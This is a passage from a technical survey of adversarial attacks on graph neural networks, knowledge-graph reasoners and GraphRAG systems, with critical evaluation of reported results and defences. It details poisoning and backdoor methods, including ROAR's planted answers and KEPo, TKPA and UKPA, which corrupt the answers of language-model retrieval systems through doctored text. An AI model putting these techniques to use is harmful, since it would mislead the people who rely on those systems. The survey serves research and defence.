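Here Â encodes the edges, X the nodes' features and W the learned weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that this simplification gives a direct formula for how one changed edge or feature alters the class probabilities. The attacker can use it to score candidate changes, make the best one and repeat.

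Nettack also has a degree constraint, meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. In many graphs, a few nodes have very many edges and most have few. Nettack uses a statistical test to reject any change that would make this distribution of degrees look different from the original. The test covers the whole graph, so the target's own degree can still change.

Dai and colleagues, also in 2018, trained a reinforcement learning agent to change edges, using the classifier's responses as feedback. The agent has to query a model but doesn't need gradients. It chooses the two ends of an edge one after the other, which avoids comparing every possible pair. Banerjee and colleagues' agent later chose the head, relation and tail of a triple in the same way.

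Zügner and Günnemann followed in 2019 with Metattack, which poisons a graph to lower accuracy across all test nodes. Training consists of many steps of the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇L_train(θₜ, A)

where θ holds the network's weights, α is the step size and A is the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for each unlinked pair. Metattack treats the entries of A as continuous numbers and applies the chain rule backwards through all the steps. The result, a meta-gradient, estimates how changing each entry would affect the network after training. The attacker flips the most promising entry and repeats the calculation.

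Bhardwaj ruled out this approach for embeddings, but it works for a GCN because the adjacency matrix A is part of the network's formula. The graphs are also much smaller. The citation graph Cora, for example, has 2,708 nodes and about 3.7 million possible edges.

### Changes at test time and before training

An attacker can use the same changed edge for evasion or poisoning. Evasion is easier because the model's weights are already fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the inner half of the two-level problem, which is training. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that poisoning by differentiating through training, as Metattack does, almost always does more damage than reusing the changes that worked for evasion.

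An evasion attack still works after the network is retrained on the poisoned graph, and is often slightly more effective. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks in over 453,000 experiments. With one changed edge per target, Nettack caused undefended networks to misclassify 27.8% of targets without retraining and 32.5% after retraining, averaged over four networks and three graphs.

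Success also depends on which nodes the researchers attack. Most earlier studies followed Nettack's procedure, which picks some targets by the classifier's confidence and others at random, and so includes few nodes of high degree. When Ngo and colleagues included such nodes, the attacks made the classifier mislabel only 5% to 28% of them, even without a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of edges needed to mislead a network about one node usually grows in proportion to the node's degree. This carries over well to embeddings, where entities with few triples are the easiest to move.

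### Why the methods did not transfer directly

Zhang and colleagues developed their attacks on knowledge graph embeddings for TransE, TransR and RESCAL, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed theirs for DistMult and ConvE. None of these models is a graph neural network, because none uses message passing. ConvE does use convolution, but over the numbers in a triple's head and relation vectors, whereas a GCN's convolution runs over a node's neighbours. In the five embedding models, neighbours influence each other only through training. Results for these models may therefore not hold for R-GCN or the related CompGCN, which researchers have tested separately.

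Attacks on graph neural networks did not transfer easily to knowledge graph embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons in 2019. First, existing attacks were designed for graphs with a single type of node or edge. An attacker on a citation graph chooses only which nodes to link, while an attacker on FB15k-237 must also choose among 237 relations. Second, some attacks depended on the mathematical form of the target model. For example, two poisoning attacks on node embeddings worked only on methods that could be rewritten as matrix factorisation, and many knowledge graph embeddings cannot be rewritten this way.

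Bhardwaj adds that the earlier research focused on undirected graphs and on networks that do not scale to large knowledge graphs. The attacks also scale poorly. On a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, Ngo and colleagues could finish testing only three of their seven attacks within a 120-hour limit.

Another obstacle is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field, so attackers on citation graphs tend to add edges between dissimilar nodes. In a knowledge graph, links between dissimilar nodes are normal. The relation bornIn, for example, always joins a person to a place. Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack was the strongest attack on their three homophilous graphs but the second weakest on two graphs whose linked nodes tend to differ. On one of those two, Squirrel, a single edge chosen by Nettack caused a GCN to misclassify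 1.9% of targets at test time, compared with 69.9% for the PR-BCD attack. Neither graph is a knowledge graph, but the result suggests that the best attack on citation graphs may not be the best on triples.

### Attacks on networks with several relations

Researchers have since developed attacks for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes or edges. *HeTa* (2025) divides these attacks into targeted and global attacks, and proposes a general attack model for heterogeneous networks.

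Some recent attacks are backdoors, in which the attacker plants a pattern during training and uses it to control later predictions. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) introduced one for heterogeneous networks, with fixed trigger nodes and connections. *HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a different trigger for each victim node. The method first finds neighbours that strongly influence the class the attacker wants. A generator then creates new nodes with features like those of ordinary nodes and connects them to these neighbours. To avoid conspicuous hubs, the method uses the 90th percentile of existing degrees to guide how many connections a trigger has. The attack is meant to leave accuracy on other nodes unchanged, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

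Blackknife, by largely the same team, works at test time and assumes much less access. A 2026 survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), notes that real attackers may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, as many attacks assume. The attacker in Blackknife sees only the edges attached to the chosen targets, their true labels, and the features of the nodes involved. The attack never queries the victim. It proceeds as follows:

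1. Train a surrogate with R-GCN's update on the visible edges of all targets.
2. Give each possible change a strength s between 0 and 1. The edge's weight becomes b + (1 − 2b)s, where b is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a new one, so raising s gradually removes the first kind and adds the second.
3. Adjust these strengths by gradient steps to favour a wrong class, with penalties for dissimilar new edges and for structures that a trained detector recognises as altered.
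4. Convert the best changes into pairs, each deleting one edge and adding another of the same relation.

Each target keeps its number of edges for every relation, a stricter condition than Nettack's.

Gao and colleagues tested five graph neural networks on three graphs: ACM (papers), DBLP (authors) and IMDB (films). The Blackknife attack had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 combinations of graph, network and budget. The table shows the percentage of initially correct predictions that became wrong for one network, HGT, with up to three deletions and three additions per target. The figures for random rewiring are calculated from Blackknife's reported advantage over it.

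| Attack or defence | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 31.8 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Dai and colleagues' agent | 9.8 | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| HGAttack | 40.8 | 32.0 | 23.8 |
| GHAttack | 23.5 | 59.2 | 50.2 |
| Blackknife | 84.3 | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| Blackknife against a similarity filter | 83.3 | 68.2 | 54.2 |
| Blackknife against a separate detector | 64.7 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

On every graph, random rewiring did better than at least one of the three earlier attacks, so beating those attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. The advantage over random rewiring, between 24 and 53 percentage points, better measures what the optimisation contributes. Six changes are also a lot on graphs as sparse as ACM and IMDB, which have only about three edges per node, so three rewirings can replace much of a target's neighbourhood.

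These graphs have four or six edge types, far fewer than the 237 relations of FB15k-237. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, tested a graph neural network on Freebase itself, but changed the questions, not the graph. The system first retrieves a subgraph for each question, and the network then looks for the answer in it. They reworded questions without changing the answers, for example by reversing the order of the reasoning steps. The share of correct answers on one benchmark fell from 52.9% to 0.68%. When they kept the original subgraph and changed only the question given to the network, the share stayed at 52.76%.

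Nearly all the damage therefore arose in retrieval, before message passing began, but the reason is less clear. Kumar and Mishra argue that the new subgraphs contain the answer in 74% of cases but no longer have a path to it that the network can use. Yet the old and new subgraphs had an overlap of 0.885, where 1 means identical, so an almost complete collapse is surprising.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

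A defence can do well in a test only because the attacker did not account for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 defences for graph neural networks and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. They then designed an adaptive attack for each of seven popular defences that cover a wide range of approaches.

The Jaccard-GCN defense removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this can restrict the search to edges between nodes similar enough that the defense keeps them. A first working version of this attack took about half an hour to develop.

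SVD-GCN defends a graph neural network by replacing the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only the graph's main patterns, which filters out most of the edges added by the Nettack attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues broke this defense in three days. They estimated how well each possible edge would survive the approximation and used these estimates to guide their attack. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML, a version of the Cora citation graph, then reduced accuracy to below 24%.

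Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40% on average. This measure summarises accuracy over a range of attack budgets, so accuracy itself did not necessarily fall by 40%. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. A few, such as GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, kept an advantage in some settings.

Recent evaluations do not always meet this standard. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the best defence on homophilous graphs was GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. When Nettack poisoned one edge, GNNGuard reduced the share of Cora targets misled from 33.5% to 7.5%. But GNNGuard is one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues had already weakened, and Ngo and colleagues did not test fully adaptive attacks. In 18 of 45 poisoning tests with defences, the most damaging attack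 was a simple baseline that picks edges based on nodes' degrees and features, probably because the more elaborate attacks had been optimised for the wrong model. On a graph with little homophily, GNNGuard removed every edge, which prevented any attack on the edges from succeeding but also lost all the information in them.

*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results under "adaptive" attacks, but the attacked graphs come from a collection by Mujkanovic and colleagues and were built to defeat four other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues offer the collection as a minimum test and warn that it cannot replace an attack designed for the defence being tested. One version of GPromptShield classified 63% to 66% of nodes correctly on these graphs. Its accuracy on the clean graphs was 75.9% for Cora ML and 59.7% for Citeseer, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by roughly 10 to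 13 percentage points on Cora ML and did not lower it on Citeseer. Attacks designed for GPromptShield might have lowered its accuracy more on both datasets.

RGDM, a defence that adds synthetic nodes and edges to the attacked graph, comes closer to passing. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an adaptive attack in its evaluation and describes the improvement over a strong existing defence as consistent but modest. Part of the benefit may come from diluting the altered edges. On Citeseer, adding 785 synthetic edges reduces the proportion of altered edges from 25% to about 20.6% without removing any of them.

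A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's next move. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) gives the first certificates for graph neural networks against poisoned node features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen et al., 2026) extends the protection to edges and labels. Its method divides the edges into separate parts, trains one network on each part and has the networks vote on each node's class. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If 800 networks split 500 to 300, changing 99 edges cannot alter the result, because it can at most narrow the vote to 401 to 399.

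Dividing a sparse graph leaves too few edges in each part. With more than 50 parts, Cora ML has almost no edges left in each, and the vote becomes less accurate than a model that ignores edges. Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore add artificial edges within each part, between nodes that a first network places in the same class. This restores accuracy on the unattacked graph to about 76%, but it relies on homophily and requires too much computation for a graph of 169,343 nodes.

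The voting argument would also work for triples, since each triple can be assigned to a single part. The artificial edges would not carry over unchanged, because belonging to the same class does not justify linking two entities with a relation such as bornIn or locatedIn.

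## What happens when a learned system answers multi-step questions from a poisoned graph?

Link prediction fills in the missing part of a single triple, but many practical questions require several triples. A security analyst might ask how to stop the malware that targets BusyBox, a software package common in small networked devices, and launches denial-of-service attacks. The question doesn't name the malware, so a program answering from a knowledge graph has to find malware that meets both conditions and then find what mitigates it.

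Researchers often call this task knowledge graph reasoning, but the systems they attack under that name mostly estimate their answers. Some turn the whole question into a vector and look for entities near it, while others pass text derived from the graph to a language model.

### Searching near an embedded query

The analyst's question is a conjunctive query, a list of conditions that must all hold, with variables for the unknown entities. A SPARQL engine answers it by finding every combination of stored triples that fits. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, give two reasons for using a learned system instead. Exact matching tends to take exponentially more computation as the query grows, and real graphs lack many of the triples needed for a match.

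The learned system has two kinds of operator, usually small neural networks trained on sampled questions and answers. A projection operator takes an entity's vector and a relation, and produces a vector for the entities linked to that entity by that relation. An intersection operator merges several such vectors into one that represents the entities meeting all the conditions. The system starts from the entities named in the question, applies the operators in turn, and returns the entities whose vectors lie closest to the result.

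The invented TransE vectors from the first section can illustrate this. Let projection simply add the relation's vector, and let locatedIn be (0.1, 0.1). The question of which country contains Ana's birthplace becomes

Ana + bornIn + locatedIn = (0.7, 0.6)

This point lies 0.1 from France, 0.22 from Lyon and 1.1 from Japan, so the system answers France. It never establishes that Ana was born in Lyon. If someone deleted both triples after training, the system would still answer France, whereas an exact engine would return nothing. The learned system always returns an answer, because some entity is always the nearest.

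This is useful when a graph is incomplete. To test it, Xi and colleagues removed the facts relevant to their test questions from the graph before training, so the systems had to predict the answers. One system, which identifies software vulnerabilities, still had a Hits@5 (the share of questions with the correct answer in the top five) of 1.00.

### Planting an answer with ROAR

Xi and colleagues designed an attack on such systems called ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations). The attacker picks a trigger, such as vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, and tries to make the system give either a chosen answer or any wrong answer to all questions containing it. Xi and colleagues call the first a backdoor attack and the second a targeted attack, though both are targeted in the sense used so far.

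The attacker knows part of the graph (70% of the facts for the security questions and 50% for the others) and the type of embedding, but not the network's architecture or training questions. Poisoning then takes four steps:

1. Train a surrogate system on the known part of the graph.
2. Find vectors for the trigger's entities and their neighbours that would produce the planted answer, keeping all other vectors fixed.
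3. Search for triples that would push the real vectors towards those positions.
4. Get these triples into a source from which the victim builds its graph.

The second step minimises

average of d(q, a*) over trigger questions + λ · average of d(q, correct answer) over other questions

where d is the distance between a question's vector and an answer's vector, a* is the planted answer, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to leaving other questions alone. The third step gives each candidate triple (v, r, v′) a fitness,

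fitness = −d(projection of v by r, v′)

and keeps those with the highest values. A candidate qualifies only if its relation already links entities of the same two categories somewhere in the graph. Working in this order gets around the obstacle that Bhardwaj described, that no differentiable function leads from the triples to the vectors. The attacker first decides where the vectors should go, and only then looks for triples.

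The second variant changes the query instead of the graph. A malware author can make a program display an extra behaviour, which the analyst then adds to the query as a further condition. The attacker chooses the behaviour so that the query's vector moves towards the planted answer. A third variant alternates between choosing triples and choosing the extra condition, fitting each to the other.

The extra condition affects an exact engine differently. For any conjunctive query q and extra condition b, over an unchanged graph,

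answers(q ∧ b) ⊆ answers(q)

Adding a misleading condition to a query can make an exact engine lose the correct answer, but it cannot add an answer that the original query excluded. With a learned intersection, it can do both. Suppose vectors are single numbers and the intersection operator takes their average. If two true conditions both give 2 and a misleading one gives 11, the query moves from 2 to 5, and an entity at 5 that meets neither true condition now ranks above the correct answer at 2.

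### How well ROAR worked

Xi and colleagues built their own systems for security, medicine and general knowledge. The security graph combines public databases of vulnerabilities, attack techniques and fixes, and has 996,000 facts. The medical graph comes from a drug-repurposing collection and has 5.6 million facts. The two general-knowledge graphs are extracts from Freebase and WordNet. The security system represents a query as a box, the medical system uses a vector, and the two general-knowledge systems use a probability distribution.

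The table shows how often the planted answer appeared in the top five for questions containing the trigger. "Earlier attack" is the better of two link prediction attacks that Xi and colleagues adapted to the task.

| Question | No attack | Earlier attack | False triples | Misleading condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Security: mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
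| Medical: diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Medical: treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Xi and colleagues highlight the 0.97 for treatments as an attack success rate, but it counts any place in the top five. The planted answer's MRR was 0.71, which means it ranked first for between 44% and 65% of the questions. Each row's result also comes from only one trigger and one planted answer. In the treatment row these were a sore throat and throat lozenges, which are related anyway. The Freebase pair was much less natural, with *The Communist Manifesto* as the answer to questions about the degree of Doctor of Medicine, but the combined attack still reached 0.88.

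Making the system fail was easier for some questions than others. The combined attack reduced Hits@5 from 0.98 to 0.06 for vulnerabilities, but only from 0.78 to 0.45 for treatments. Xi and colleagues attribute such differences to the graphs, since a treatment in the medical graph links to 16.2 diagnoses on average, while most fixes in the security graph belong to a single vulnerability.

ROAR lowered MRR and Hits@5 on other questions by at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.12 for the adapted attacks, so an operator who monitored average accuracy would probably notice nothing. The combined attack came close to its best result with about 50 to 100 false triples and one or two misleading conditions. With 200 triples, it was less effective at promoting the planted answer, perhaps because triples chosen one by one interfere with each other.

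The attack depends more on the attacker's surrogate than Xi and colleagues suggest in their summary. They report that ROAR remains effective when the surrogate and the victim use different types of embedding, but false triples alone then raised the planted answer's Hits@5 for vulnerabilities by only 0.14, compared with 0.50 when the types matched. The combined attack weakened less, raising it by 0.34 instead of 0.66. Results also dropped sharply when the attacker knew less than about half of the security graph or a third of the others.

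The system was harder to mislead when a question had extra conditions, because each one constrains the answer. It was easier to mislead when a question had a longer chain of relations, which Xi and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate over successive approximate projections. Exact matching does not introduce these errors.

### What two countermeasures cost

As a first defence, Xi and colleagues deleted the triples with the lowest fitness, assuming that false triples fit badly with their surroundings. The table shows Hits@5 on ordinary, unattacked questions after this filtering.

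| Share of triples removed | Vulnerability | Diagnosis | Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

When the attacker used only false triples, raising the filter rate from 10% to 30% lowered the planted answer's Hits@5 for vulnerabilities by 0.23, but it also lowered the system's score on ordinary vulnerability questions by 0.21. One reason may be that the filter scores triples with the same fitness formula that the attacker uses to select them. The attacker computes it on a surrogate with altered vectors, so the two rankings differ, but the false triples are still likely to fit better than random ones.

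The second defence is adversarial training. The defender generates a version of each training question with misleading conditions and trains the system to give the original answer to it. This weakened attacks that plant a chosen answer, especially when the defender trained on more misleading conditions than the attacker later used. It helped much less against attacks that aimed only to produce a wrong answer, and it does nothing against attacks that use only false triples, because the questions then contain no misleading conditions. Xi and colleagues measured how much adversarial training weakened the attacks but, unlike with filtering, did not compare this with any loss in performance on ordinary questions.

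ROAR inserts its triples directly into the graph. Xi and colleagues note that a real attacker may have to find an input, such as a threat report or a working program, from which the victim would extract those triples. When a language model does the extraction, the attacker needs only ordinary text.

### How GraphRAG turns text into answers

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a language model passages from a document collection along with each question. Plain RAG picks passages that resemble the question, which works badly when the answer depends on facts scattered across many documents. GraphRAG, which Microsoft introduced in 2024, first builds a knowledge graph from the documents. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe the process as follows:

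1. Divide the text into short chunks.
2. Have a language model extract entities and relations from each chunk as a small graph.
3. Merge the small graphs, so that mentions of the same entity become one node.
4. Divide the merged graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes, and write a summary of each.
5. For each question, retrieve the relevant summaries and have a language model answer from them.

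Suppose a system extracts from one chunk that Ana was born in Lyon, and from another that "the city" is in France. The graph contains a path from Ana to France only if the system uses the same node for "Lyon" and "the city". If it creates two nodes, the path is missing, even though each triple matches its sentence.

The language model generates the final answer as text that is likely given the question and the summaries. No step in this process applies a rule or checks that the answer follows from the triples. The model can skip a relation or use what it learned in training instead of what the summary contains. The graph organises the evidence, but the inference is learned, as it is in a system that embeds queries.

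The attacker also needs less access than in earlier attacks. Someone who can edit a web page that the system will index doesn't need to access the graph directly, know its relation names or train an embedding, because the victim's extraction program turns the attacker's text into triples.

### Why ordinary text poisoning does worse

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that building a graph makes the system more resistant to simple poisoning than plain RAG but also gives attackers new openings. *KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains the resistance. An instruction hidden in a document, such as one to disregard earlier instructions, contains no meaningful entities or relations, so extraction leaves it out of the graph. Attacks on plain RAG typically combine a false claim with wording that resembles the question, which gets the passage retrieved. In a graph,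 the question-like wording yields no complete triple, and the false claim yields a few nodes with weak links to everything else. These nodes form a small, isolated community, which ranks low in retrieval.

Their measurements support this. The table gives average success rates over three question sets. GPT-4o judged whether each output supported the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG target plain RAG, while GragPoison (from *GraphRAG under Fire*) and KEPo target graph-based systems. Global search ranks whole communities by their summaries, and local search ranks individual nodes and edges.

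| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, global | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

All four attacks did equally well on plain RAG, and all did worse on every graph-based system. Global search was the most resistant, because a short false passage can hardly dominate the summary of a large community.

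### Four ways to poison the text

GragPoison exploits relations that several questions share. Questions about the nationality of anyone born in Lyon all depend on the link between Lyon and France, so one false link can corrupt the answers to all of them. Liang and colleagues insert text that introduces a false relation, add text that reinforces it, and embed both in a coherent narrative. In the comparison above, Chen and colleagues found GragPoison weaker than CorruptRAG on every graph-based system, even though CorruptRAG was not built for graphs. An attack designed around shared relations may lose much of its advantage when questions share few relations.

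KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) presents the true fact as outdated instead of contradicting it. The attacker invents a history in which the fact was once correct but later events replaced it with the false answer. Because this history mentions the true fact, extraction links the false triples to the genuine community, and the dates can lead the language model to conclude that the false answer is now correct.

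Chen and colleagues justify this using conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is given what came before:

perplexity(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here |Y| is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the new text. Suppose a false claim has ten tokens with an average probability of 0.1 given the true fact. Its perplexity is 10. Suppose also that a ten-token history, with an average probability of 0.2 per token, comes before the claim and makes it almost certain. The perplexity of all twenty tokens is then (0.2¹⁰)^(−1/20), or about 2.2. The argument depends on the history being easier to predict than the bare claim, and part of the drop in perplexity comes from averaging over more text.

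Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, KEPo succeeded in only 10.3% of cases with GraphRAG's global search, slightly less often than CorruptRAG. The success rates also include questions that the system got wrong before the attack. Among those it had answered correctly, KEPo succeeded in 27.1% of cases with global search and 63.1% with local search. Linking the false histories for several questions added only one or two percentage points.

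Both of these attacks add text, whereas two attacks by Wen and colleagues change a few words of existing text. The targeted one, TKPA, looks for a small community in which an entity from the question is central, finds the passages that produced the triples around that entity, and has a language model rewrite the most influential ones. It produced the attacker's answer for 93.1% of questions on *The Little Prince*, and for 89.5% and 91.2% on Wikipedia's articles about the 2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble, compared with about 70% for PoisonedRAG.

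The universal version, UKPA, aims to damage answers in general rather than starting from a particular question. It weakens the wording the system uses to recognize that two passages refer to the same thing, such as pronouns and descriptions like "the city" in the example above. Individual sentences keep their meaning, but the merged graph breaks into pieces. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms without targeting these references lowered it only to 85% on both.

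Wen and colleagues generated only 20 to 30 questions per document, so one question changes a success rate by three to five percentage points. Every accuracy they report for UKPA is a multiple of 5%, which suggests they used 20 questions. If so, the fall from 95% to 50% is a difference of nine questions.

The share of text changed is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues pair the 93.1% success rate with 48 changed words out of 94,496 in *The Little Prince*, but 48 is the minimum for that book and the average is 155. The book has about 17,000 words in English, so 94,496 looks like a count of characters. If it is, the average change was about 0.9% of the text. If UKPA's total has the same problem, its 60 changed words out of 134,072 would be roughly 0.25% of the text instead of under 0.05%. These edits would still be small, but a careful editor of a Wikipedia article would be more likely to notice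 them.

After UKPA changed 60 words in the Russo-Ukrainian War article, GraphRAG's graph of the article kept only 28% of its 379 edges, a loss of more than four edges per changed word, though new edges brought the total to 390. As with retraining an embedding, some of the difference may have nothing to do with the attack. Language models do not always extract the same triples from the same text, and Wen and colleagues did not compare the clean graph with a second one built from unchanged text.

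### Tested systems and defences

The studies of TKPA, UKPA and KEPo tested mostly different defences, so their results do not show which of the three attacks is hardest to stop.

| Attack | Systems | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TKPA | Microsoft GraphRAG | Perplexity filter; language model as detector | F1 of at most 0.13 |
| UKPA | Microsoft GraphRAG, LightRAG | The same two; comparison with the original text's meaning | F1 of at most 0.11 |
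| KEPo | GraphRAG, LightRAG, HippoRAG 2, plain RAG | Rewording the question; an instruction to ignore planted commands; detecting such commands | Success fell by at most 0.6 points |

The best detector against TKPA found 12% of the altered passages, and 14% of its alarms were correct. KEPo's tests were less demanding, because two of the three defences look for or override commands hidden in the text, and KEPo's invented histories contain no commands.

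The studies also differ on what an attacker has to know. Wen and colleagues describe an attacker without access to the victim's graph, yet TKPA selects its passages by analysing a graph's communities and central nodes. An attacker could presumably build a similar graph from the same public text. Chen and colleagues excluded TKPA and UKPA from their comparison because they considered the attacks to require full access to the document collection. KEPo needs only the system's original answer and a place to publish text.

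Knowledge graphs could be poisoned through text extraction before GraphRAG, because biomedical researchers also build them from published papers and use them to validate discoveries and generate hypotheses. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether a malicious actor could poison these graphs with machine-written text. A false link between a drug and a disease could then affect researchers who never read the paper it came from.

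### When does the answer depend on the graph?

The attacks above suggest that a few false facts can control a system's answers. In an earlier experiment, however, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered every edge of a graph, and the question-answering models built on it did about as well as before (*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*).

Raman and colleagues studied two models, RN and MHGRN, that choose between possible answers to everyday questions. Each model uses the language model BERT to turn the text of the question and answer into a vector, then combines it with a vector for the relevant part of ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts. They trained the models on the original graph, froze them and then changed the graph, so this was evasion rather than poisoning.

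In the main test, a reinforcement learning agent replaced the relations with implausible ones while trying to keep accuracy high. Simpler methods did not account for accuracy. One replaced each relation with the least plausible alternative, and another deleted all but ten edges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
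|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations changed by the agent | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| Separate model without a graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

On OpenBookQA, RN scored the same with ten edges as with the whole graph, 4.8 points above the model without a graph. That advantage cannot come from facts RN finds in the graph at test time, because hardly any are left. It may come from training with the graph or from the extra network that processes it. RN kept 2.8 of the 4.8 points even with the graph's vector set to zero.

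On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simpler changes removed the whole benefit of the graph, and only the agent's changes preserved part of it. The agent's aim was the opposite of an attacker's, so its success shows only that some large changes are harmless. Still, the worst result in the table is only 6.2 points below the original, because most of the models' accuracy comes from the text.

Raman and colleagues found a similar split in two recommendation models, KGCN and RippleNet. Swapping relations between edges barely changed the models' scores on either dataset, whereas deleting nearly all the edges brought the scores to about the level of a model without a graph, or lower. The models' results depended on which items were connected but depended little on the type of connection, so an attack that only mislabels relations would achieve little against them.

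The models' explanations were also a poor guide to how they used the graph. MHGRN gives each path through the graph a weight, and developers can present the path with the highest weight as the reason for an answer. Three people rated such paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original CommonsenseQA graph scored 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance to the question. Paths from the altered graph scored 0.35 and 0.12. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but they could follow few of the paths from either graph.

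How much an attacker can achieve through the graph therefore depends on what other information the system has. The systems ROAR attacks rely on the graph alone, since both the entity vectors and the operators come from it. RN and MHGRN also have the text of the question and BERT's training. GraphRAG is between the two, because its language model has already learned many facts. Chen and colleagues observe that such a model can correct a clearly inconsistent claim when it already knows the answer, so they disguise the contradiction as a history. GraphRAG should be easier to mislead about private documents or recent events, which its model doesn't know about and for which people most need retrieval.

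Success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues' separate figure for questions the system initially answered correctly helps somewhat, but those answers may have come from the graph or from the model's memory. Asking each question again without retrieved text would help tell the two sources apart. An exact reasoner doesn't need this control, because it derives every answer from the stored triples.

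## How does exact symbolic reasoning fail when its facts or rules are changed?

An exact reasoner derives every answer from stored facts and rules, so an attacker who can read both can often predict the effect of an edit. The table lists the main ways to mislead or disable such a system, though researchers have demonstrated only some of them as attacks.

| Attacker's move | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
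| Delete facts | Conclusions disappear, or a wrong answer replaces the right one | Demonstrated on a system that answers questions through SPARQL |
| Add false facts | False conclusions follow | Demonstrated on a cybersecurity graph |
| Change a rule or axiom | Conclusions change throughout the graph | Theory |
| Add a contradiction | Everything follows, or the reasoner stops | Theory |
| Submit input that takes too long to process | No answer | Documented weakness in a method for preparing graph data; theory for reasoners |
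| Exploit a faulty translation into a query | A correct answer to the wrong question | Rewording attacks on a learned system; theory for exact ones |

### What additions and deletions can do

A set of facts and rules entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the facts and rules are true. With plain Horn rules, entailment is monotonic. If Con(G) stands for everything that follows from a graph G under fixed rules, then

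if G ⊆ G′, then Con(G) ⊆ Con(G′)

This holds because a derivation depends only on triples that are present. Adding (Lyon, locatedIn, Spain) doesn't change the two triples that prove Ana was born in France, so that conclusion still follows. Adding a fact therefore never removes a conclusion, and deleting one never creates a conclusion. This isn't guaranteed with embeddings. In the experiments described earlier, some random deletions raised the targets' scores.

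Many practical systems go beyond plain Horn rules, and several common features break monotonicity:

- **Negation.** Suppose a rule allows payments to any supplier that is not on a sanctions list. Deleting the triple that lists a supplier creates a permission, and adding a false listing removes one.
- **Defaults.** A default holds unless something marks an exception. One example comes from Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*: an adult's heart rate is normally between 70 and 90 beats per minute. A reasoner assumes this of Ana until someone adds the fact that her heart is abnormal.
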